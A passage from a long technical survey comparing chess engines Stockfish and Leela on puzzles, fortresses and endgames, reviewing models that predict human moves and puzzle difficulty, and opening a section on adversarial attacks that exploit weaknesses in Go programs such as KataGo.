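Stockfish found the mate after searching about 1.9 billion positions. The mate is 29 half-moves away, but Stockfish had to reach a nominal depth of about 40, probably because its shortcuts cut back its search of lines in which White sacrifices material. In the original version, Stockfish did not have the winning move among its top five at depth 30 and scored White's best option at −3.62. By depth 39, it had found the winning move and scored it at +5.44.

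Leela had not found the mate after searching 60 million positions. At the engines' speeds in the 2021 final, that search would take Leela about seven minutes, while Stockfish's would take 13 seconds.

Leela's search made 92% of its visits to a knight capture and 0.36%, or about 216,000, to the correct first move. The policy network had given the capture only about twice the probability of the correct move, which cannot account for a 250-fold difference in visits. Maharaj and colleagues point to another output of Leela's network, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. Once Leela evaluated every move as losing, the search concentrated on the one predicted to make the game last longest.

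Given the correct first move, Leela found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's network therefore guided the search well after that move. If the move had kept its 0.36% share of visits, Leela would have needed about 1.5 billion positions to solve the whole puzzle.

The result fits the prediction, but it comes from one puzzle and one network. Nearly everyone who tried the puzzle in Brussels failed, so it does not show people doing better than Leela, as fortresses do.

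### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Leela's network does some calculation of its own, so the contrast between Stockfish's calculation and Leela's intuition is not sharp. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network T82 without search. They chose 22,500 Lichess puzzles that T82 solves and a weaker version does not, and looked for signs that T82 represents the third half-move, which is the player's move after the opponent's reply.

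They found three:

- The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, as in the study of ladders in Leela Zero. When they did this for the square where the third half-move would land, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%.
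- One component of the network often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough in more than 10% of the puzzles to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- A simple program that reads the network's internal numbers could name the landing square of the third half-move 92% of the time. The same kind of program managed 15% on a network with random weights.

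The first two are the stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the information and does not merely contain it. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found weaker traces of moves up to the seventh half-move, far short of the 29 in Plaskett's puzzle. It also found evidence that the network considers more than one line.

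The network can also find the right move in a middle layer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The final output was correct in 23,601 other puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

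About 87% of the 8,648 puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network's final choice was a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to counteract this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

Search should correct most of these errors in Leela. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose, so a few visits to each would favour the correct move. The bias is more likely to matter when a sacrifice gains an advantage only many moves later, since the value estimate may then be wrong too.

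### Endgames with known results

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to count the move errors of Leela 0.27 on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They left out positions where every move leads to the same result. The table gives overall error rates, calculated from their counts.

| Leela's network | No search | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
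| Early network (600060) | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network (608927) | 0.23% | 0.003% |

With the strong network and 400 visits, Leela made about one error in 29,000 positions, and none with three pieces. In many of the endings it handled draws more accurately than wins. The main exception was queen against rook, where the strong network without search went wrong in 2% of drawn positions but only 0.15% of won ones. Draws make up 3.4% of the positions in that ending. Haque and colleagues also found that the network made more errors in positions with an uncommon distance from mate. Both results suggest that the network had seen too few examples of these kinds of positions, although Haque and colleagues did not count the positions in its training games.

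A little search sometimes made Leela's choice of move worse. In one position, the network alone ranked a winning pawn move first, but its value estimate was higher for a king move that only draws. With up to 1,600 visits, Leela chose the king move. At about 2,200 visits the search went deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on Leela played the pawn move. In another position, the network chose a drawing move, and so did the search until about 12,000 visits, when it found a winning one.

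Sadmine and colleagues later compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29.0 on about 18.4 million positions with three to five pieces, including a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish made errors in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made errors in 1.32% and 1.07%. The results differed greatly between endings.

| Ending | True result | Stockfish | Leela |
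|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook against rook | win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Pawn against pawn | draw | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |

Leela made fewer errors in all seven sets of drawn four-piece positions. Stockfish did better in all three endings in which White had a queen and another piece against a pawn. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish to predict and draws are easier for Leela. The overall error rates only weakly support this, because the drawn positions include about 106,000 in which White has a lone bishop or knight against a bare king and cannot lose.

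The settings also make the comparison hard to interpret. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option then allowed. That option exists to weaken Stockfish, so it may make fewer errors at full strength. Stockfish has no policy network, so even its "raw" choice of move must involve evaluating the positions its moves lead to. Leela's error rates for queen against rook and pawn against pawn were about four times those Haque and colleagues found with an older version of the program, which suggests that Sadmine and colleagues used a weaker network or setting.

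They then let each engine search 400 positions in four of the sets where the gap had been large. Both made far fewer errors, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But at the speeds in the 2021 final, Stockfish searches more than 430,000 positions in the time Leela takes to search 400. So the test shows that Leela's evaluation is better when both engines search the same number of positions, but it doesn't show that Leela plays these endings better in a real game.

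Sadmine and colleagues may have found a type of position that people handle more easily than Stockfish does without search. Human players rarely miss a chance to capture a pawn when it is all the weaker side has left. In won positions with queen and rook against pawn, Stockfish without search made errors about five times as often when White was attacking the pawn as when the pawn was safe. The rate was still only about 0.4%, and they do not say how many of the errors were failures to take the pawn. In most of the other endings, errors were less common when the pawn was under attack.

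### Leela's fortress of April 2025

The game described at the start shows the difference between the engines in a position with many more pieces. Stockfish, playing White, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Black's king, and was about to win the pawn on h6. On move 47 Leela captured on f5 with its queen, a white pawn took the queen, and Leela moved its bishop to f6. Leela then brought its king to d8 and a knight to f8, and its pieces covered every square through which White's queen could enter Black's position.

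Stockfish shuffled its queen and rooks until move 83, then gave up a rook to open the position. McShane calls the sacrifice the only try. The timing also fits how engines behave as a draw under the fifty-move rule approaches. If the moves he omits included no captures or pawn moves, the draw was due at move 98, 30 half-moves away. The fortress still held, but Stockfish won the match. McShane does not give the engines' versions or time limits.

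Two earlier games support the same conclusion. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports that in the fortress game, which Leela drew from a lost position, Stockfish's evaluation stayed above +3, equivalent to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves. In the other game, Leela reached a position that it went on to win, but Stockfish didn't evaluate the game as favoring Leela until several moves later, after searches of hundreds of millions of positions.

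These games show that Leela sometimes recognises a fortress that Stockfish cannot, but not how often. The two earlier examples come from people who trained the network, and McShane chose his for a chess column. Nobody has counted the games in which Leela made the same kind of mistake.

### Composed fortresses

The LessWrong essay on blocked positions, which also appeared as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, asserts that Leela does no better than Stockfish on them. It does not name a network or give search settings. Copeland makes the milder claim that engines with neural networks give less weight to material but still struggle when extra material is useless.

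The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested this in 2021 by collecting fortresses, varying them by adding or removing pieces, and trying several of Leela's networks on them. According to Zahavy and colleagues' summary, even the best network did not solve every position after a million visits. Sometimes the search hardly examined the right move, and sometimes Leela chose the right move but evaluated the position incorrectly. Results improved when the search explored more widely, or when Steingrimsson considered several of Leela's top moves and led the engine through the position in stages.

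Zahavy and colleagues built a larger test, the Penrose set. It has 53 positions, including Penrose's two, fortresses from Guid and Bratko's study, and many variations. The program has to judge whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the test measures errors in evaluation rather than in choosing moves. The table shows the results of long searches, in which the conventional engines had 20 minutes per position on 16 processor threads and the AlphaZero programs had 100 million visits.

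| Program | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 45% |
| Team of ten AlphaZero players, if any one is right | 55% |

AlphaZero judged fortresses better than Stockfish 8, which evaluated positions with the old weighted sum, but worse than Stockfish 15, which has a neural network. On this evidence, the AlphaZero design has no general advantage in judging fortresses. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting them. The code helped most when time was short. With two minutes per position, Crystal judged 54% correctly, compared with 42% for Stockfish 15.

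The study was mainly about the team, whose ten players share one network. A label fed into the network specifies which player is in use. During training, nine of the players earned an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the others, so they learned different styles. This helped on the Penrose set, but only if someone who knew the answer picked the right player. When a rule chose the player from the search results alone, the team judged 50% of the positions correctly, about the same as its best single member. The rule worked better in ordinary chess, where choosing a player to suit each opening gained the team about 50 Elo points over AlphaZero.

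Zahavy and colleagues also examined why AlphaZero fails on these positions. With a smaller training run and a million visits, AlphaZero evaluated only 3.6% of the set correctly. Stricter scoring may partly explain why this is lower than 45%, since the paper uses two tolerances for a correct estimate. They then trained another copy that started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the answers, and it evaluated 96% correctly.

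Zahavy and colleagues next tested the program on positions it had not trained on. When they trained it on 36 positions chosen at random, it got 88% of the other 17 right, but most of those 17 were close relatives of training positions. When they instead held back the Penrose Institute's position and all its variations, and trained the program on everything else, it got only 12% right, so it had learned particular walls and not a general idea of a fortress.

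Before the extra training, its evaluations of the institute's position were erratic. The position is a draw, although Black is far ahead in material. The network alone predicted a win for White, but after search the program predicted a loss for White. An engine that overvalues material would have predicted a loss even without search, so these errors seem more likely to come from the position being unlike those the network had trained on.

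That probably explains much of the difference between the game of April 2025 and the composed positions. Leela's fortress arose in ordinary play between engines, with a normal set of pieces, and its training games probably contained many similar defences. A network's training games are much less likely to include a queen and two rooks shut in behind a wall of pawns. In both cases, a person can find the squares where the attacker might enter and check whether the defender covers them all.

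Leela's network also improved greatly in those years, and its developers replaced the older convolutional design with a transformer, which links distant squares directly. Some of the composed positions may therefore have become easier for it. Running a 2025 network on the Penrose set would show how much of the difference comes from the network rather than the positions.

It is also uncertain whether people find the whole set easy. Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most such puzzles, but they did not test this on people.

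### Why the faults survive testing

Every change to Stockfish has to pass test games in which the new version plays the old one. According to *Chessformer* (2026), the project runs these games on thousands of processor cores and tries more than 10,000 changes a year.

A rough calculation shows why fortress detection has trouble passing. If it earns an extra half point in one game out of a thousand, the average score rises by 0.0005, or about 0.35 Elo. If doubling the speed adds 50 Elo, new code that slows the engine by 1% lowers its rating by about 0.7 Elo, so the change would make the engine weaker overall.

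Even with no slowdown, the developers would need well over a million games to distinguish a gain of 0.35 Elo from chance, assuming about a third of the games have a winner. These figures are only illustrative, because it is unknown how often fortresses decide games between engines.

Testing against an older version of the same engine makes the problem worse. The old version also misjudges fortresses, so it will not steer towards them as Nakamura did against Rybka. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handles fortresses correctly. Crystal shows that people are willing to write such a program for analysis, but its score on the Penrose set suggests that the general problem is harder than the commenter thought.

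The most recent releases are much stronger than earlier ones. *Chessformer* reports that a transformer network with 191 million adjustable numbers made Leela over 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of similar size did. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. With the new networks, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one major engine cup and won two other tournaments with about 40 entrants each.

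Stockfish may also have come to evaluate some positions more like Leela, since the network in Stockfish 19 was trained on positions that Leela had scored. Its small network can probably reproduce only part of Leela's evaluation, mainly in the kinds of position in the training data. The gains in Elo are weak evidence on this point, since evaluation errors hardly affect ratings.

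## Models trained to predict human moves and difficulty, from 2020

The measures in the section on engine search estimate human difficulty from what an engine finds as it searches deeper. Since 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks on millions of games between people to predict the next move. Given a position and a player's rating, such a network returns a probability for every legal move. The probability of the correct move estimates the share of players at that level who would find it.

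### Why a weakened engine does not err like a person

Chess sites usually create weaker computer opponents by limiting how far an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes the engine play more like a weak person. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each. They left out the first ten half-moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. They measured each engine's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which it chose the person's move.

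Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves. At every depth it matched strong players better than weak ones. For players at almost every level, the strongest versions made the best predictions, although they play far better than those players. A version limited to depth 1 predicted better than one limited to depth 5.

This is probably because an engine that searches three half-moves ahead finds nearly everything within that distance and nothing beyond it. A beginner may calculate a forced line of five half-moves and still overlook a bishop across the board that is attacking the queen. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group that developed Maia, writes that limited Stockfish seems to play ordinary Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in.

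McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training. The strongest version matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish. But each version was about equally accurate for players of every rating. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A half-trained Leela is weak because it has played too few games against itself, and there is no reason to expect it to lack the same knowledge as a human beginner.

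### Maia

Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but it learned from games between people instead of self-play. Its policy network learned to predict the move the person played rather than the best move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without searching.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating of the players it matched best |
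|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

Each Maia is most accurate for players rated close to those it learned from. Maia 1900 matches only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. This suggests that players at a given level share characteristic mistakes. If weaker players chose the same moves as stronger ones except for more frequent random blunders, a network trained on their games would have no advantage in predicting their moves.

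No program could predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on another day.

Adding a small tree search of ten steps lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search corrects some of the errors that Maia is supposed to predict. Giving Maia the previous twelve half-moves raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

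Each Maia plays better than the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare it to a committee, which averages out its members' individual mistakes. If six out of ten players find the right move in each of ten positions, a typical player gets about six positions right, but a program that always plays the most popular move gets all ten. An estimate of difficulty therefore has to use the probabilities Maia assigns to moves, not just the move it chooses.

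When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position that its developers describe, the nine networks predict that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of about 1500.

### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained other networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They estimated this chance from how often Lichess players had won from positions with the same Stockfish evaluation. Half the moves in the test were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

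| Method | Position only | With ratings, clock times and Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Convolutional network | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The earlier study of endgames with up to six pieces reached 75%, but it had exact results from tablebases and covered a much narrower range of positions.

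In a further test, the networks had to predict whether more than 10% of the players who had faced a common position blundered in it. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. This task is closer to predicting a position's difficulty, and it is probably easier because averaging over many players removes some of the chance in any single decision. But exact positions seldom recur in the middle of a game, so nearly all the examples came from openings and late endgames.

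McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried to predict blunders with Maia's move-predicting networks, but the specialised networks did far better. Although they give no figures, the result is a reason to be cautious about difficulty estimates based only on move probabilities.

### Maia-2

Maia's nine networks learned separately, so their predictions for one position can change erratically from one rating level to the next. They may predict that players find the right move at 1300, miss it at 1400 and find it again at 1500. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives the position and both players' ratings. The ratings affect which features of the position the network emphasizes.

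Maia-2 learned from 169 million games at rapid time limits, which are slower than blitz. Its average accuracy over three groups of players was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia. When Tang and colleagues trained it only on the games Maia had used, it still reached 52.74%, so most of the improvement came from the new design.

Maia-2's predictions also changed more smoothly with rating. In 27% of test positions, the probability it assigned to the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale, compared with only 1% for the original Maia. The test is strict, since a position fails if the probability dips even slightly at any step.

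Smooth predictions make it easier to compare positions at neighbouring ratings, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found endgame positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model that always predicted fewer blunders at higher ratings would get those positions wrong. Tang and colleagues designed Maia-2 to encourage smoothness without forcing it, but they did not test it on such positions.

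### Allie and thinking time

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which takes the moves played so far as a sequence and predicts the next one, as a language model does with text. Allie started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was then trained on 91 million blitz games. It also predicts the result of the game and how many seconds the player will think.

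In a test on 884,049 blitz positions, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves. Maia matched 51.6%, using the network closest to each player's rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model not trained specifically for chess, matched 53.7% when given a written record of the game.

The correlation between Allie's predicted thinking times and the real ones was 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement. Allie tended to predict times that were too short, probably because players make most blitz moves in under five seconds.

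Thinking time is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it reflects how hard a position looks to the player, which can differ from how often players go wrong. A player may think for a long time about two good moves when either would be right, or fall into a trap at once because nothing seems wrong. A useful estimate of difficulty would combine thinking time with the chance of an error. A position where players move quickly and often make mistakes would be a likely trap.

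Zhang and colleagues used the predicted times to decide how much Allie should search. In one version, the number of search steps was proportional to the predicted time and averaged 50 a move. They tested several versions in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed 50 steps a move and 2528 with the variable number. With the same average amount of search, Allie therefore gained about 200 points by searching more on moves where it predicted a person would think longer.

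Search raised Allie's overall accuracy in predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the improvement coming at ratings of 2300 and above. Some opponents complained that Allie thought for a long time when only one move was reasonable, and that it blundered late in games. But they knew they were playing a program, and Allie's move predictions became more accurate towards the end of the game.

### Maia-3

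Maia-3, the human-prediction model in *Chessformer*, has the same transformer design as Leela's recent network. It uses the whole position to calculate how strongly each pair of squares should influence each other. For example, it can learn to link squares a rook's move apart when there is a rook to move between them. Its training data was blitz games from 2023 to 2025, sampled so that every rating level counted equally.

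The table shows results on the same blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues used for Allie. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest rating) | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with adjustable search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
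| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2's lead over Maia is smaller here than in its own tests, perhaps because Maia-2 was trained on slower games. It also takes only the current position as input. Tang and colleagues left out earlier positions because they thought these had little influence on a player's decision, but *Chessformer* found that accuracy improved substantially when the network also received the previous seven positions. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no further gain. This agrees with the earlier finding that players blunder at different rates in the same position depending on the opponent's last move.

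### Search and the strongest players

Maia-3 becomes less reliable at the very top of the rating scale. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, left Maia-3 unchanged and trained a small additional network to adjust its probabilities. This network also receives Stockfish's evaluation of each of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated above 3000.

Between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data for ratings above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as engines or flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, which left 105 players rated above 3000.

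To check how much of the improvement came from the extra training on games by strong players, Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent in a measure of prediction error, so most of the gain came from the search. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's preferred move was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided, which suggests that these players had calculated far enough to see the problem.

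Below 2800, the adjusted model was hardly better than Maia-3, but Carlson supplied few Stockfish evaluations at those ratings, so this result does not show that search is useless for predicting weaker players. A parallel experiment in Go is better evidence. Search made almost no difference to predictions for strong amateurs but reduced the error by about 2% for professionals. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it does not depend on players having memorised moves from modern engines.

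### KataGo's human-imitation network

The Go experiment started from a network that KataGo's developers released in July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it was trained on many human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. A user can get the likely move of a weak amateur, or of a professional from a particular era, and compare it with the ordinary self-play network's top move.

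Go programs imitated human players before chess programs did. *KataGo v1.15.x*, a forum discussion of the release, points out that training on human games was the normal method before AlphaZero. The programs Crazy Stone and Zen had networks trained this way, which played at a low to middling dan level (strong amateur) without search. KataGo's version uses one network for all ranks and offers it alongside the program's usual analysis.

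### From move probabilities to a difficulty estimate

One can estimate a puzzle's difficulty from the probability the model assigns to the required move at several player ratings. If the solution has more than one move, a simple estimate is the product of the moves' probabilities.

Suppose the solution to puzzle A starts with a quiet rook retreat, followed by an easy capture, and the solution to puzzle B is a single move that breaks a rule players normally follow.

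| Player's rating | A: first move | A: second move | A: whole solution | B: only move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20% |
| 1500 | 30% | 90% | 27% | 25% |
| 1900 | 60% | 95% | 57% | 30% |

Puzzle A is harder than puzzle B for players rated 1100, about equally hard for those rated 1500, and much easier for those rated 1900. A single rating for each puzzle would not show this reversal.

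The probabilities can still produce a rating. Solving the Elo formula for the puzzle's rating D gives

D = S + 400 × log₁₀((1 − p)/p),

where S is the solver's rating and p is the chance of success. For puzzle A, this gives about 1524 from the first row, 1673 from the second and 1851 from the third. The answers differ because success at A rises more slowly with rating than the Elo formula assumes. Another option is to report the rating at which half the players succeed. Drawing a straight line between the last two rows puts that at about 1800.

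This calculation probably makes puzzles look harder than they are. The models were trained on games, many of them blitz, in which nobody tells the player that a winning move exists. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is a solution and can usually take as long as necessary to find it. Multiplying the probabilities may also understate success, since players often find the first move by seeing the second.

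### Predicting puzzle ratings directly

Other researchers train a network on puzzles whose ratings are already known. Miłosz and Kapusta built GlickFormer, a transformer that receives the solution's moves and the positions in which the solver has to move. It processes the positions separately and then combines them, so it can account for how the puzzle develops.

GlickFormer's average error on 42,000 Lichess puzzles held back from training was 218 rating points, compared with 227 for a simpler transformer that received all the positions at once. If the ratings followed a bell curve, predicting the average rating for every puzzle would give an average error of roughly 430 points, about twice GlickFormer's.

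Uncertainty in the ratings explains only a small part of the remaining error. If it were the only cause, about 95% of predictions would fall within two rating deviations (Glicko-2's measure of uncertainty) of the recorded rating, but only 50% of GlickFormer's did.

GlickFormer came 11th in a competition on predicting puzzle difficulty at the 2024 IEEE BigData conference. Its mean squared error was 75,995 in the preliminary scoring and 158,292 in the final scoring, or typical errors of about 276 and 398 points. A model's accuracy on one set of puzzles may therefore not hold for another.

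The winning team, bread emoji, dealt with this problem by training a strong predictor on the Lichess puzzles and then rescaling its predictions to suit the competition's own puzzles, which were fewer and had noisier ratings. Woodruff, Imbing and Cognetta describe an improved version for the follow-up competition at the FedCSIS conference in 2025. They combined more networks, made training more stable and added one more piece of information about each puzzle. They finished second, with a mean squared error about 3.9% from the winner's.

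The 2025 organisers also gave every team the success probabilities that Maia-2 predicted for each puzzle, so they could combine move prediction with direct prediction of ratings. Björkqvist, who had come third in 2024, used a fine-tuned version of Maia-2. In a separate task, the organisers asked teams to identify which puzzles their own models would do worst on.

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to Leela's network and trained it on six tasks, including estimating how difficult and how interesting people find a puzzle. The model received the numbers inside Leela's network directly, and it did at least as well on every task as models trained for that task alone. A version that received only a written list of Leela's moves and evaluations made no progress on judging interest. Leela's network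 may therefore contain information about what appeals to people that its usual output leaves out.

### Who attempts a puzzle

The limitations of puzzle ratings also carry over to models trained on them. One is that a site does not give its puzzles to a random sample of players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million Chess.com users. The site normally chooses a puzzle rated within 200 points of the user's rating. After one failure, it chooses one rated between 300 points below the user and 100 above, and after four failures, between 600 and 200 below.

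Under these rules, a puzzle rated 1500 goes only to users rated between 1300 and 2100, so its rating provides no direct evidence about how a player rated 900 would do. Using the Elo formula to predict that player's result requires assuming that success changes with rating in the same way for every puzzle.

Puzzle B's rating in the invented example depends mostly on who attempts it, because strong players do only slightly better at it than weak ones. The formula gives it a rating of about 1341 if only players rated 1100 attempt it, and about 2047 if only players rated 1900 do. A network trained to reproduce such ratings would learn this effect as if it were a property of the position.

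Users who fail a puzzle also tend to receive easier ones next. They may be tired or discouraged by then, which would make the easier puzzles look harder than they are. Nie and colleagues did not measure this effect.

### Counter-intuitive puzzles

A puzzle can also be difficult because the right move looks wrong. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, set out to produce such puzzles automatically and needed a way to measure the quality. They used a short engine search to represent a player's first impression and a long one to represent the truth. The measures they considered were:

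- the difference between the short and long searches' evaluations of the move
- the total difference over the whole course of the search
- the point at which the evaluation settles down.

Their final score is a weighted sum of statistics from Stockfish and AlphaZero searches. They chose the weights by testing the score on positions already known to be counter-intuitive. The depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution had the most influence. A puzzle also needed a single solution, so the best move's winning chances had to exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5 on the scale they used.

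Only 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles met the standard, as did 0.22% of the positions produced by a network trained to imitate Lichess puzzles. Feng and colleagues then trained the network further by rewarding it for each success, which raised its share to 2.5%. At first, the network learned to repeat a single high-scoring puzzle, so they changed the training to reward only positions sufficiently different from earlier ones. Chess experts rated the resulting puzzles as more counter-intuitive than a set from books.

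The score resembles Biswas and Regan's swing, and it can likewise overrate positions that people solve with a simple rule. The experts' ratings are good evidence that the selected puzzles surprise strong players, but they do not show how often ordinary players solve them or whether a higher score means a lower success rate.

Like the Lichess collection, the method leaves out positions that a long engine search gets wrong, such as many fortresses.

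### Fortresses and the reasons behind a move

No one appears to have published a test of Maia, Allie or their successors on fortresses. One test that would be simple to run is to compare Maia-3's predicted probability of the losing rook capture in Penrose's 1994 pawn-wall position, at ratings from 1000 to 2000, with how often real players choose that capture.

In many other fortresses, nearly every move holds the draw, so the model's move prediction would reveal little and its prediction of the result would be more useful. Allie learned to predict results entirely from games between people, without engine evaluations. On ordinary positions, its predictions agreed with the actual results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did after a search of a million positions. If people often draw a certain kind of blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as won, Allie could in principle have learned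 this from the results.

Networks trained to predict blunders or puzzle ratings are less likely to show such a difference, because Stockfish's evaluations determined which moves in their training data counted as mistakes or solutions. But Allie may also fail on composed fortresses, as AlphaZero often did, because ordinary games contain very few similar positions.

Even a correct prediction would not explain how people recognise the draw. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a decision. If Maia gives the rook retreat in puzzle A a probability of 10%, the other 90% of players may never have noticed the move, or they may have considered it but rejected it after a miscalculation. The probability does not distinguish between these two mistakes, which a teacher would treat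 differently.

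## The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs, 2022 to 2023

Positions that strong engines misjudge are rare in ordinary games, so they are hard to find through self-play or in a database of human games. In 2022, Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program to beat the engine KataGo and studied how it won. They found that KataGo often fails to defend groups that form a closed loop.

### Exploitability

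A program's results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to how it would do against one that had learned its weaknesses. Exploitability measures how much a program loses, compared with perfect play, against whichever possible opponent does best against it. That opponent may play badly against everyone else.

Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the program plays half its games with each colour. No opponent can win more than half its games against a perfect player, because one colour always wins with correct play. If the best opponent wins a share w of the games, the program's exploitability is

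w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

This is 0 for a perfect player and 1 for a program that the best opponent always beats.

Finding a program's best opponent exactly requires searching the whole game. Researchers have done this for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) proposed training an opponent instead. The program under test stays fixed, as part of the environment, while a second program learns to beat it by trial and error. The second program may not find the best strategy, so its win rate gives only a lower limit on how exploitable the tested program is.

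Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of its games of Go when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits, so AlphaZero's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 with it. But this copy had never played against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from games between other programs. Their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above that of the best player. The result therefore left open whether a clearly superhuman program had such weaknesses.

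### Adding meaningless stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan and colleagues looked for single positions that programs misplay instead of a strategy for beating them. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. A stone counted as making no difference if it changed the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points, according to KataGo with 800 visits. The attack succeeded if the program under test chose a good move before the change but afterward chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points.

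In one example, Black can capture a large white group, and KataGo finds the capture on the original board. With one black and one white stone added, it saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which Lan and colleagues found at least one such position for KataGo.

| KataGo's visits | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
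|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These figures are high partly because there were about 600,000 altered positions to choose from in each game, and only one had to succeed. The fall at 50 visits suggests that search corrects many of the errors.

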